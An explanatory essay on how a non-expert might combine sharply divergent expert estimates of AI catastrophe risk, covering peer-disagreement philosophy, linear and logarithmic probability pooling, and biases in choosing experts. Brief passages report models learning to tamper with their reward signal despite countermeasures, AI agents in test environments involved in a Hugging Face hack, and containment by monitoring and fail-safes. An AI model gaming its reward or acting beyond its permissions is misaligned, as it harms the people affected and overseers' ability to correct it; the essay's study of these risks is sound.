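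Forlini reports that LeCun calls those incidents "totally preventable" and blames AI companies' poor grasp of cybersecurity. An OpenAI safety researcher made the same diagnosis in the same week, but saw it as a main reason AI may do "great harm to the world". LeCun is talking about what good engineers could prevent, and the researcher about what companies are doing now. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, from November 2026, Bengio worries that society isn't ready for what is coming, a concern closer to the researcher's. A forecast depends more on what companies and governments will do than on what they could do.

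LeCun also proposes hard-wiring objectives into an AI so that it cannot produce anything that violates them. He thinks writing these objectives would be like writing laws. In 2023 he also said that engineers had not begun to solve the safety problem, because nobody had a good design for a superintelligent system. His proposal is for the kind of AI he wants to build. If LLMs reach human level after all, he will have been wrong about capability, and his main safety argument won't apply to them. In Seoul he said that developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers. Uuk and colleagues found some evidence that this may not be enough. In experiments, models learned to tamper with their reward signal, and standard countermeasures did not fully stop them, although the tampering was rare.

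Other well-known sceptics make narrower claims. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, argues that AI will not wipe us out by 2030, but accepts that it poses many real risks. A reader could agree with all of this and still believe the alarmed expert's estimate of 20% by 2100.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly for calm, in a view they call "AI as normal technology". They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet did, but to spread over decades, because organisations have to redesign their work, train people and satisfy regulators before they can use a new invention for anything important. They also think people can keep control of AI without first solving alignment, by limiting what AI systems have permission to do, monitoring them and building in fail-safes, as we do with other dangerous machines.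 They expect the worst harms to come from people. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan had already argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that the greatest risks have historically come from those who control a technology.

Soares and Yudkowsky reply that AI is unusual because its makers do not understand how it works inside. They ask readers to imagine physicists who could grow ever larger nuclear bombs without knowing why they exploded, and argue that disagreement among those physicists would not be reassuring. Sceptics can answer, as AI Impacts notes, that people bred animals and used biological products long before they understood the mechanisms. People have also owned software far better than themselves at particular decisions without losing power to it.

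The events of 2026 fit the normal-technology view in one respect. Forlini reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face hack, as officials do after an ordinary industrial accident. But the agents were still in test environments, and slow adoption by hospitals and banks does not protect anyone from a system that causes damage before its release.

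The view mostly concerns containment and timing. Someone who fully accepted it on containment, but otherwise agreed with the alarmed expert, would multiply 90%, 45% and 10% to get 4%. To get down to 0.1%, they would also need an argument about misalignment.

### Eight weeks of debate between the two camps

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project is the most careful attempt to find out which premises explain the disagreement between sceptics and worried experts. Rosenberg and colleagues chose sceptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament, and worried experts whom they expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Every two weeks, participants held a one-to-one video call with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarise the other's position. The sceptics also read essays on AI risk and questioned specialists. The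 median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

By the end, both groups could state the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main reason they disagree. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, so the gap narrowed only a little. Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to how politicians and the public had reacted to AI, not to the debate. The highest final estimate among the sceptics was 2%, and the lowest in the worried group was 2.4%.

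Researchers who work with their opponents commonly keep their original views. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had done such work, found that about 34% reported a change in belief, 24% reported none, and most of the rest said it was complicated. A sceptic or an alarmed expert who holds the same view after a serious debate is not necessarily closed-minded.

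The participants and organisers also came up with about 250 ideas for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change the estimates. The groups forecast that even the question about METR finding dangerous abilities would close only about 5% of the gap. This is partly because someone whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of it later rising above 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Expecting the next few years to change little is therefore consistent with a sceptic's low estimate.

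The cruxes also show what kind of evidence each side wants. The sceptics distrusted theories with many steps, but said that real demonstrations of harmful power-seeking or of new lethal technologies would make them more worried. The worried group cared most about progress in alignment research, and would have become somewhat less worried if years passed without dangerous abilities appearing. Both sides deserve credit for saying this in advance. But the same event can convince one side and not the other, because someone who expects AI to be safe will look for an innocent explanation, as LeCun did with the Hugging Face hack.

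The groups agreed on more than their estimates for 2100 suggest. The worried group was no more confident than the sceptics that AI would outperform people in most mental work by then. Over a thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of very bad outcomes at 30%, close to the worried group's 40%. If the risk were the same in every century, the sceptics' figure would be about 3.5% per century. Many sceptics described their own estimates as worryingly high.

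The remaining dispute was largely about speed and resilience. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which leaves time to notice dangers and respond. The worried group started from the extinctions that followed the arrival of humans on most continents. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* adds that the two sides differed over how well humanity can coordinate and regulate AI. On resilience, the sceptics were much more confident that someone would survive and rebuild than that nothing terrible would happen. Their median estimate for the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years was 1%, about eight times their figure for existential catastrophe. The worried group's median was 32%, only 1.6 times its figure for existential catastrophe.

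For sceptics like these, the premise that matters most may be failed containment. One might reach a total of 0.1% by assigning probabilities of 90% to capable AI, 11% to misalignment and only 1% to failed containment. Raising misalignment to the alarmed expert's 45% would increase the total only to 0.4%, but raising failed containment to 50% instead would increase it to 5%. The reader therefore has to find out which premise each sceptic is confident about. Confidence in slow change is easier to check than confidence about a machine's motives, because anyone can watch how quickly AI improves and governments respond.

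### When an argument can outweigh a majority

A single mathematician with a counterexample can refute a conjecture that hundreds of colleagues believe, because anyone competent can check the counterexample. If a sceptic had an argument like that, the number of experts who disagreed would not matter. Arguments about AI risk can rarely be checked this way. Soares and Yudkowsky see the persistent disagreement as a sign that the field is immature, which seems right. But they go too far in suggesting that those who dismiss the danger offer few counterarguments, since the sceptical forecasters offered many.

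An argument can still justify siding with an outnumbered sceptic if it addresses the factor that makes the most difference, applies to the systems companies are building, and has held up against attempts to refute it. For example, a sceptic might show that a particular training method makes AI systems accept correction even when this prevents them from achieving their goal. If other teams then got the same result on much stronger models, and alarmed experts who examined the work began lowering their estimates, a non-expert would have good reason to follow the sceptic before most of the field did. LeCun's hard-wired objectives could eventually support an argument like this, but so far they are a proposal.

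A persuasive argument justifies a much smaller shift towards the sceptic's estimate than a conclusive one does. A reader might agree with the alarmed expert about capability and containment but be 80% sure that the sceptic is right about misalignment. Their probability of misalignment would then be 80% of 2% plus 20% of 45%, or 10.6%, and their estimate of catastrophe would be 4.8%. They would have to be 99.5% sure of the sceptic's argument to bring that estimate down to 1%.

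## Combine the estimates instead of picking one

A reader who has checked two experts' credentials, interests, records and arguments will usually trust both to some degree. The reader then has to combine their estimates, 0.1% and 20%, into a single number that reflects that trust. Philosophers have argued about how much people should change their views when they disagree, and statisticians have studied how to average their probabilities. The choice of method matters a great deal when the estimates are this far apart. With equal trust in both experts, one standard average gives 10.05% and another gives 1.56%.

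### What a disagreement should do to your belief

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) describes a case that David Christensen made famous. Five friends agree to split a restaurant bill evenly. Christensen works out in his head that each owes $43, but a friend who is just as good at arithmetic gets $45. Christensen thinks he should now be about as confident in $45 as in $43. This is an example of the equal weight view, on which the opinion of an epistemic peer, someone as likely as you to be right, counts for as much as your own. On this view, you can discount a peer's opinion only for reasons independent of the disagreement. For example, you could discount your friend's answer because they were on their third glass of wine, but not because you got $43.

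Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the view by asking what would follow if it were false. Suppose you and a friend judge a long series of horse races and never learn the results, and that each time you disagree, you are entitled to be 70% confident that you were right. After enough disagreements, you would be almost certain that your friend is the worse judge. Elga finds this absurd, because you would have learned only that the two of you disagree.

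Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, accepts that if two equally reliable thermometers read 68 and 72 degrees, neither owner should favour their own. But he rejects the equal weight view for people, who can misread their evidence. In one case, the evidence supports a hypothesis only to 30%, but two people carelessly arrive at 70% and 90%, then compare notes and settle on 80%. Kelly doubts that this makes 80% reasonable, because the evidence still supports 30%. On his "total evidence view", that evidence counts along with people's opinions about it. Defenders of equal weight reply that a competent person's opinion is evidence too, even when it misleads, or that the two people responded properly to each other and erred only in their initial estimates.

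Both sides are mainly advising people who already have an opinion. A reader with no view of their own is instead comparing two other people's estimates. On the equal weight view, this reader should weight each expert by how likely that expert is to be right, judged without relying on the disputed reasoning. On Kelly's view, both experts may have misread the evidence, so the reader should also use any evidence they can assess for themselves, such as an objection that one expert has plainly failed to answer. For a reader who can assess very little of the evidence, the two views have nearly the same implications.

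Other philosophers defend keeping your own view when others disagree, because each of us has to trust our own faculties. If they are right, LeCun may be entitled to keep his estimate after hearing Hinton's. But this argument gives a bystander no reason to adopt LeCun's estimate, because the bystander would be trusting LeCun's faculties rather than their own.

A reader rarely knows that two experts are equally good. Usually, they just can't tell which is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests treating both situations alike and compares them to judging people's weights. Two strangers almost never weigh exactly the same, but if you can't tell who is heavier, you have no reason to act as if a particular one is.

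You can sometimes give an estimate less weight because it sounds crazy. Elga discusses a modest dinner for which you calculate a share of $28 and your friend calculates $280. You may favour your own answer, because you would have said beforehand that an answer you found insane was probably wrong. But if your friend finds $28 just as insane, and past disputes of this kind went each way equally often, the two answers get equal weight. Hinton calls 1% silly and LeCun calls Amodei deluded, so their incredulity gives an outsider little help.

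The reader's own incredulity is also a weak reason to dismiss a high estimate. In another of Christensen's cases, you hold one ticket in a million-ticket lottery. I check your numbers and conclude, as I expected, that you lost. You check them and say you won. I shouldn't dismiss your claim, even though I was extremely confident that you had lost. An alarmed expert deserves less trust than you do in this case, because forecasting AI is much less reliable than reading a lottery ticket. But a low starting probability is not enough to justify ignoring someone who has looked into the matter.

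### Two ways to average

The two standard methods for splitting the difference between estimates give the same or similar answers in the philosophers' usual examples. Both give 50% for estimates of 30% and 70%. When Kelly's atheist gives God's existence a 10% chance and his agnostic gives it 50%, the methods give 30% and 25%. Their answers differ much more when one of the estimates is close to zero.

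The linear pool is the plain weighted average of the probabilities, as in the earlier calculations. The logarithmic pool averages the log-odds instead. With a weight of w on the sceptic,

log-odds(P) = w × (−6.91) + (1 − w) × (−1.39)

Averaging the two experts' log-odds with equal weights gives −4.15. This is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of their odds, which is the square root of the product. The sceptic's odds are 1/999 and the alarmed expert's are 1/4, so the product is 1/3,996. Its square root is about 1/63, or a probability of 1.56%.

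| Weight on the sceptic | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 18.0% | 12.6% |
| 50% | 10.05% | 1.56% |
| 80% | 4.08% | 0.30% |
| 90% | 2.09% | 0.17% |
| 99% | 0.30% | 0.11% |

The linear pool falls below 1% only if the sceptic has more than 95% of the weight, but the logarithmic pool falls below 1% once the sceptic has just over 58%. A reader who wants a low answer can therefore get one by switching formulas, without any new evidence about AI or the experts.

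The two pools also respond differently when an expert's estimate changes. If the sceptic's estimate fell from 0.1% to 0.001%, the equal-weight linear pool would fall only from 10.05% to 10.00%, but the logarithmic pool would fall from 1.6% to 0.16%. If the alarmed expert's estimate doubled to 40%, the linear pool would double to about 20%, but the logarithmic pool would rise only to 2.5%.

Either pool scores better than picking an expert at random, whether or not there is a catastrophe, though each does so under a different scoring rule. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who tosses a coin to choose between 0.1% and 20% expects a score of 0.8190 if there is a catastrophe and 0.0200 if there isn't. Someone who forecasts the average, 10.05%, scores 0.8091 or 0.0101,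 which is better by 0.0099 in both cases. No other forecast guarantees as large an improvement in the Brier score. Under the logarithmic rule, the forecast with the largest guaranteed improvement is the logarithmic pool's 1.56%.

### What each rule assumes

Suppose one ball in 1,000 is red in one bag, and one in five is red in another. If someone tosses a coin to choose a bag and then draws a ball, the chance of red is exactly 10.05%. Over 1,000 rounds, red would come up about 100 times. Anyone who took bets at odds based on 1.56% would expect about 16 reds and lose heavily. The linear pool is right whenever one expert's model is correct, you don't know whose, and the weights are your probabilities that each model is correct.

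For a more practical example, suppose two surveyors have inspected a holiday flat. One puts the chance that it collapses tonight at 50%, and the other at one in ten trillion. Unless you are almost certain that the first surveyor is wrong, it makes sense to sleep somewhere else, even though the logarithmic pool gives a chance of only about one in three million.

The logarithmic pool suits a different situation, in which both experts interpret the same evidence with some error. If the errors are about as likely to raise someone's log-odds as to lower them, averaging the log-odds tends to cancel the errors. On this assumption, neither expert has the right model, the truth is probably somewhere between their estimates, and an estimate of one in 1,000 is as informative as an estimate of one in five.

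A commenter on the 2021 post *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated a related situation in which all the experts watched the same process unfold, but each stopped at a random moment. Experts who had seen more of the process tended to give more extreme probabilities. Averaging log-odds gave those experts more influence, and it did better than averaging probabilities, most clearly when the process was volatile.

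The main mathematical argument for the logarithmic pool is that it gives the same result whether you combine the estimates before or after updating on new evidence, provided the experts agree on the evidence's strength. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity, and only weighted geometric averages of the odds have it. Suppose again that both experts agree some news is three times as probable in a world headed for catastrophe. The logarithmic pool gives 4.5% in either order. With fixed equal weights, the linear pool gives 25.1% if you pool first and 21.6% if you update first.

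This discrepancy comes from keeping the weights fixed. The alarmed expert thought such news 1.4 times as likely as it would be in a safe world, while the sceptic thought it only 1.002 times as likely. The news therefore counts slightly in the alarmed expert's favour, and their weight should rise from 50% to 58.3%. With the new weights, the second route also gives 25.1%. So the linear pool handles evidence correctly, provided that the reader also updates their trust in the experts.

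The logarithmic pool also has a problem, because its probabilities for mutually exclusive events may not add up correctly. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The linear pool gives every event one-third, but the logarithmic pool gives each 32.5%, for a total below 100%. You can rescale the results to total 100%, but then the estimate for the first event depends on whether anyone asked about the others.

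The same thing can happen with AI risk. Suppose the sceptic's 0.1% consists of 0.09% for extinction and 0.01% for disempowerment with survivors, while the alarmed expert's 20% consists of 2% and 18%. If we pool the two outcomes separately and add the results, the linear pool still gives 10.05%, but the logarithmic pool drops from 1.56% to 0.89%, even though both experts' totals are unchanged.

Neither rule works when the experts have independent evidence. If everyone starts at 50% and two experts each find separate evidence that lowers their own estimate to 25%, the combined evidence justifies 10%, which is lower than both. Or suppose three players are each dealt one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. The first two look at their own cards, and each says that the third player has a 50% chance of winning. Their answers mean that neither has the king, so the third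 player is certain to win, even though the two estimates average 50%.

Experts on AI draw heavily on the same public evidence, so independent discoveries probably explain little of the gap between 0.1% and 20%. Random error doesn't explain it well either, because eight weeks of debate in 2023 hardly narrowed the gap between sceptics and worried experts. The two groups seem to hold rival views of how AI behaves, which is closer to the situation with the two bags and favours the linear pool.

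Both experts may be wrong. Suppose we give each a 40% chance of being right and the remaining 20% to a middle view that the risk is 2%. The linear pool is then 8.4%. The middle view would need most of the weight to bring this down to 2% or 3%. A reader who can't decide which pool applies could also give each a 50% chance and get 5.8%.

### What scored forecasts show

The logarithmic pool, which takes the geometric mean of the odds, has the better record on questions with known answers. In 2014, Satopää and colleagues found that it beat both the plain average (the linear pool) and the median when applied to about 1,300 people's forecasts on 69 geopolitical questions. On 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the logarithmic pool had a Brier score of 0.130 and the linear pool 0.138. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the scores to 0.116 and 0.122,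 about twice the gain from switching from the linear to the logarithmic pool.

Some of the logarithmic pool's advantage may come from forecasters giving probabilities too close to 50%. When they do, a method that produces more extreme answers will score better whether or not its logic is sound. "Extremising", which raises the pooled odds to a power greater than one, makes the answer more extreme still. It scored best in the 2014 study, but the researchers chose the power after seeing the results. On the Metaculus questions, a power of 2.5 made the logarithmic score worse. For our two experts, the same power would turn the pooled estimate of 1.56% into 0.003%, far below even the sceptic's estimate.

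These results also come from questions unlike ours. In a 1978 experiment with 100 trivia questions, the two pools did about equally well, but individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and in that range the pools usually differ by only a few percentage points. The scored forecasts are a good reason to use the logarithmic pool to forecast next year's elections, but a much weaker reason to use it to estimate the chance that humanity survives.

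Two examples in the comments on *Average probabilities, not log odds* show why no formula can replace knowledge of the subject. In the first, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million, and a tenth says one in ten. The linear pool is 1%, which is far too high. In the second, ten people estimate how likely you are to catch, within a year, a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine reason from the length of the sequence and say one in 100 million. The tenth looks up the sequence, finds that it occurs in every known variant of the virus that causes Covid-19, and says one in ten. The ten numbers are the same in both cases, but we should listen to the person with the high estimate only in the second.

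### The dispute over "Dissolving AI Risk"

In 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable foundation, ran a contest for essays that might change its estimates of AI risk. The fund's central estimate was a 15% chance of catastrophe once artificial general intelligence exists. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates argued for about 1.6% without making any new claim about AI. The lower number came almost entirely from a different way of averaging.

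Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of six steps, each conditional on the ones before, from strong incentives to build such AI to the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. Bates then simulated 5,000 possible worlds, drawing one person's answer at random for each step and multiplying the six together. A single low answer is enough to make the product small. For example, four answers of 60%, one of 10% and one of 100% give 1.3%. About half of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, and the geometric mean of the odds across all the worlds gave 1.6%.

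The method came from a paper on why we see no aliens. If a coin toss decided whether there were ten billion alien civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but there would still be a 50% chance of seeing none. The average is misleading here because the question is whether any aliens exist, not how many there are on average. Critics pointed out that averages of probabilities don't mislead in this way. If the coin chose between a 3% and a 33% risk of extinction, our risk before seeing the result would be 18%.

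In their starkest counterexample, there is a 1% chance that we live in a world with no risk and a 99% chance that we live in one where catastrophe is certain. The overall risk is 99%, but the geometric mean of the probabilities is zero, because multiplying by zero gives zero. Bates averaged odds rather than probabilities, and certain catastrophe has infinite odds, so the example needs a small change to apply to odds. If the risk in the dangerous world is 99% instead of 100%, the overall risk is 98% and the geometric mean of the odds is still zero.

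Bates's own results show the same problem. In about 5% of the simulated worlds, the risk was 50% or more, so those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk, already more than 1.6%. The plain average over all the simulated worlds was about 9.7%.

The earlier figure of 18.7% was higher because Bates had also used the geometric mean of odds to average the answers to each step. Most of those answers were above 50%, where this method tends to raise the average. The same survey therefore gives 18.7%, 9.7% or 1.6%, depending on where in the calculation we use geometric means.

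Bates conceded that people could dispute whether 1.6% represents fair betting odds, and cared more about the spread of possible risks than about any single average. Suppose a builder tells you that your house has a 50% yearly chance of fire if someone named Smith did the wiring, and a 1% chance if anyone else did. You need the average to price insurance, but the most valuable thing you can do is find out who did the wiring. Bates similarly recommended spending more on learning whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world. That is good advice, but until we find out, the risk we face is the plain average.

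### How one near-zero answer can take over

Before the simulation, Bates changed every answer of 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99%. Without an adjustment like this, a single 0% would have made the geometric mean zero. But Bates could equally have replaced 0% with 0.1% or 0.0001%, and a smaller replacement would have given a lower result.

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median probability of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100, but they disagreed widely about how small the risk is. Even excluding answers of exactly zero, the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest, a spread of 11 orders of magnitude. Most of the AI experts' answers for 2100 lay between one in 1,000 and near-certainty, with two far lower, but their answers for extinction by 2030 covered about ten orders of magnitude.

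An ordinary graph hides nearly all of this, because 0.1% and one in a trillion both sit on the bottom line. They also have almost the same effect on the linear pool, but very different effects on the logarithmic pool. If a third person joins our two experts and says one in a trillion, the equally weighted linear pool falls from 10.05% to 6.7%, while the logarithmic pool falls from 1.56% to 0.0006%, or about one in 160,000. If the third person instead gives a one-in-a-trillion chance of avoiding catastrophe, the logarithmic pool rises to 99.8%. If they say the risk is zero, the logarithmic pool is zero, whatever the other two believe.

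*Average probabilities, not log odds* makes this objection in general terms, arguing that an unreliable person can move an average of log-odds as far as they like but has limited effect on an average of many probabilities. An answer of one in a trillion would deserve that much influence if it rested on extraordinarily strong evidence. But people also write such numbers when they mean "it won't happen", and both kinds of answer move the average equally. Before using the logarithmic pool, a reader should ask whether anyone giving a tiny probability can explain why it is one in a trillion and not one in a million.

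A median solves part of the problem because it doesn't depend on how far the lowest answers fall below the middle. But it can also ignore high answers. If three people say 0.1% and two say 20%, the median is 0.1%, the same as if the two higher answers had been left out, while the linear pool is 8.06%. With only two experts, a median doesn't help, because it equals the plain average.

### Let new evidence change the weights

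We can update an expert's weight in the linear pool like any other probability. Suppose a reader starts by giving the sceptic and the alarmed expert equal weight. Researchers are about to test whether a method that keeps today's AI systems correctable also works on much stronger ones. The sceptic gives it an 80% chance of working, the alarmed expert gives it 20%, and it works. The sceptic gave this result four times the probability that the alarmed expert did, so the odds in the sceptic's favour rise from 1:1 to 4:1. The weights become 80% and 20%, and the linear pool falls from 10.05% to 4.08%.

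The experts will probably learn something from the test too. If the alarmed expert now says 15%, the reader should use that figure with the new weights, which gives 3.08%. This doesn't count the same evidence twice, because the expert changed the estimate based on what the test showed about AI, while the reader changed the weights based on what it showed about the expert.

In the logarithmic pool, a weight represents how precise an expert's reading is, so the ratio of 4 to 1 can't be applied directly. Weights of 80% and 20% would give 0.30%, but the test result doesn't justify that figure in the way it justifies 4.08%.

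Other evidence can go into the weights in the same way. The 2022 tournament justified a weighting of at most 2 to 1 in favour of the alarmed expert. If the reader started from 2 to 1, the 4 to 1 result would leave the sceptic ahead by 2 to 1, and the linear pool would be 6.7%. Lowering the alarmed expert's weight just because 20% sounds too high would use the disagreement as evidence about who is wrong, which the equal weight view rules out.

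A few results like this would justify an estimate close to the sceptic's. If the experts start with equal weights, two independent results that each favour the sceptic by 4 to 1 lower the linear pool to 1.3%, and a third lowers it to 0.4%. The results have to bear on the factor the experts disagree about. They also have to be independent, so three tests of the same method on similar models would count for little more than one.

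## The risk of favouring the more reassuring expert

A test result that supports the sceptic is a good reason to trust the sceptic more, but wanting the world to be safe is not, even though both lead to a lower risk estimate. Suppose two patients each have a lump, and each believes a doctor who calls it harmless. The first patient chose her doctor because he had done a thousand biopsies, before hearing his opinion. The second kept seeing doctors until one called the lump harmless. If both lumps are malignant and each doctor has an independent 20% chance of missing this, the first patient has a 20% chance of false reassurance. The second has a 67% chance if he is willing to see five doctors and an 89% chance if he will see ten. He learns very little from the good news, because he would probably have heard it even if the lump were malignant.

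Relief at a low estimate of AI risk can bias a reader's choice of expert. A reader may prefer a sceptic who knows the safety literature and gains nothing by reassuring people, and may also be relieved by the low estimate. That relief does no harm if the reader would have chosen the same expert without it.

### What choosing by answer does to the estimate

Suppose that present evidence best supports an estimate of 5%, and that experts' estimates scatter around it without bias. The log-odds of their estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall between 0.7% and 28%. Someone who picks an expert without regard to the estimate is as likely to end up above 5% as below it.

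Someone who always takes the lowest estimate does worse as the number of experts grows. On average, the lowest of two draws from a bell curve lies 0.56 standard deviations below the centre, the lowest of ten lies 1.54 below, and the lowest of 100 lies 2.51 below. With ten experts, a centre of −2.94 and a standard deviation of 2, the typical lowest log-odds are −2.94 − (2 × 1.54) = −6.02, a probability of 0.24%.

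| Experts consulted | Typical lowest answer | Typical highest answer | Right estimate suggested by a lowest answer of 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 14% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 0.24% | 53% | 2.1% |
| 100 | 0.035% | 89% | 13% |

A reader who looks for the most frightening of 100 experts will typically find one who says 89%, and is then as far from 5% in log-odds as the reader who settles on 0.035%. The experts in this example are all honest and equally competent, so the error comes entirely from how the readers choose.

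The last column works backwards from the lowest answer to a best guess, assuming you know nothing else about the risk. If you consult only one expert, who says 0.1%, your best guess is 0.1%. If 0.1% is the lowest answer from 100 experts, it suggests that the right estimate is about 13%, because you would expect one of the 100 to say 0.1% even if the right estimate were that high. A writer who quotes one sceptic without saying how many people they consulted leaves out a fact that can change the reader's best guess a hundredfold.

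A version of this problem arises in American lawsuits when one side consults several experts and presents only the most favourable opinion to the court. Robertson's *The problem of biased experts, and blinding as a solution* discusses this practice, which the law professor Jonah Gelbach calls "expert mining". Gelbach considers making litigants disclose how many experts they consulted. A judge could then make at least a rough version of the correction shown in the table.

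Real opinion seems to vary at least as much as a standard deviation of 2 implies, even if that sounds large. With a median of 5%, that standard deviation would give a mean of about 13%. Among the AI researchers who answered AI Impacts' first question in 2023, the median was also 5%, but the mean was 16.2%. Some of that variation came from people understanding the question differently, so it isn't all error.

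The assumption that experts' estimates scatter evenly around the right answer is more doubtful. If most experts share a mistake that one sceptic has avoided, the lowest estimate could be the best. The calculation shows that being the lowest is no reason to trust an estimate, but it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong.

Even a reader who doesn't choose which experts to hear may get a selected pair, because a broadcaster who wants a lively debate will probably invite one guest from each end of the range. If the guests are the lowest and highest of ten experts in this example, their estimates are 0.24% and 53%. The logarithmic pool gives the right answer, 5%, but the linear pool gives 27%, so a reader who takes a plain average of the two can end up far too alarmed. The linear pool is still the better method if the two guests hold rival theories and one of them is right.

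### Wishful thinking

Psychologists have had trouble showing that people believe things because they want them to be true. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier laboratory studies, which had mixed results and mostly offered people a chance of winning something. Engelmann and colleagues suspected that fear of a bad outcome would affect people's beliefs more than hope of a good one.

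In their first four experiments, 1,114 people classified patterns on a screen as one of two types. One type carried a one in three chance of a mild electric shock or, in three of the experiments, a loss of money. Participants' answers didn't affect whether the shock or loss followed, and a correct answer could earn a bonus, so the sensible strategy was to look carefully. Participants correctly identified 78.1% of the harmless patterns but only 69.8% of the threatening ones.

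If the two types of pattern were equally common, people were right 76% of the time when they reported a threatening one, which was the unwelcome conclusion, and 72% of the time when they reported a harmless one.

Engelmann and colleagues also set out a model of why people might deceive themselves. The amount of wishful thinking is

W = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ)

Here Z is how bad the outcome would be, q is the chance that it follows a threatening pattern, and σ is how much the person suffers from anticipating it. M is the reward for being right, and λ is the mental effort of believing something false, which is greater when the evidence is clear. On this model, people deceive themselves most when the outcome is terrible, the evidence is unclear and they lose little by being wrong. An ordinary reader thinking about AI risk is in much the same position.

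The experiments confirmed only part of the model. Wishful thinking increased when the patterns were harder to tell apart, from about 2 percentage points for easy patterns to 8 for the hardest in the electric-shock experiment. But raising the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 made no statistically significant difference, so we can't conclude that the prospect of extinction would produce enormous self-deception. Larger rewards for accuracy didn't reduce wishful thinking in the first three experiments, even when the researchers multiplied them by up to 200.

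Rewards reduced wishful thinking only in the fourth experiment, where participants could take as long as they liked to look, and only among people who used the time to become more accurate. For AI risk, this suggests that trying harder to be objective may achieve little unless the effort goes into finding better evidence. Reading what LeCun's critics say about his argument on dominance could help someone choose between the figures 0.1% and 20%.

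A fifth experiment, with 600 people, found the same bias when the researchers described the money as a possible loss but not when they described it as a possible gain. The effect recurred across several tasks, but the same team ran all of them. A threat that arrives within eight seconds is also very different from one that may arrive by 2100. Engelmann and colleagues warn that the size of the effect depends heavily on context.

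People can also avoid a frightening conclusion by not looking into it. Gowers admits that part of him actively resisted thinking about extinction from AI because he feared it would force him to face moral responsibilities he would rather avoid. He wondered whether he could look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years and didn't make a big effort to reduce it. Years earlier, he had avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* after hearing that nobody could read it without becoming a vegetarian. He put off reading Soares and Yudkowsky's book for a similar reason, then read it within 24 hours when a colleague gave him a copy.

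Gowers is one person, and he doesn't say that fear made him adopt a low estimate. But his account describes a motive that the experiments with shocks leave out. He dreaded what a high estimate would require of him, as well as the danger itself. Someone with that motive may never compare a sceptic with an alarmed expert, because they take the first reassuring article as reason enough to stop reading.

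### Judging experts by whether they agree with you

A reader who prefers a sceptic's answer may sincerely believe they are responding to the sceptic's qualifications. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2010) studied why the public disagrees about facts on which most scientists agree. They described scientists with excellent credentials to members of the American public, and varied whether each scientist called a risk, such as climate change or nuclear waste disposal, high or low. Participants were more willing to accept a scientist as an expert when the scientist's position suited their own values.

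Credentials are a poor way to choose between LeCun and Hinton. The two shared a Turing Award, so a reader can side with whichever one they already favour and feel that they are deferring to a great scientist.

The bias can also favour the more alarmed expert. People whose values make them suspicious of industry may more readily recognise expertise in someone who warns of an industrial danger. A reader who distrusts technology companies may well find the alarmed expert's view of AI more agreeable.

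### Evidence that people overweight the alarming expert

Some experiments found the opposite of wishful thinking. For *Communication of Ambiguous Risk Information*, Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1991) asked 646 adults recruited at a shopping mall in Greensboro, North Carolina, to imagine moving to one of two areas. For the first area, two studies gave different estimates of the risk of an illness caused by pollution. For the second, the risk was known exactly, and a computer adjusted it until the person found both areas equally attractive.

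In one version, the two risk estimates for nerve disease were 110 and 240 cases per million. Someone who gave them equal weight would put the first area's risk at 175. The average answer was 191, and 13 of the 58 participants answered 240, as if they had ignored the lower estimate.

Much of this came from the order of the studies. When other participants saw the 240 first and the 110 second, the average was 170, and only one of 29 answered 240. In effect, people gave the higher study 62% of the weight when they read it last and 46% when they read it first. Those weights average 54%, which slightly favours the more alarming study. If we gave the alarmed expert in our invented pair 54% of the weight instead of half, the linear pool would rise only from 10.05% to about 10.8%.

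The typical person in the study gave an answer close to the midpoint, and a minority with extreme answers produced most of the effect. Readers of AI forecasts face a much wider gap, since 20% is 200 times 0.1%, while 240 is only about twice 110. Someone who adopts one of the two forecasts outright could therefore be much further off.

In *Smoking status and public responses to ambiguous scientific risk evidence*, Viscusi describes a later survey by the same researchers that tested whether the source of an estimate made a difference. Participants compared cancer estimates from government scientists and from scientists working for the polluting industry. Discounting a polluter's reassurance would be reasonable, but participants gave too much weight to the higher estimate whichever source it came from, especially when the experts disagreed. Smokers did this less than non-smokers and were more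 likely to average the two numbers.

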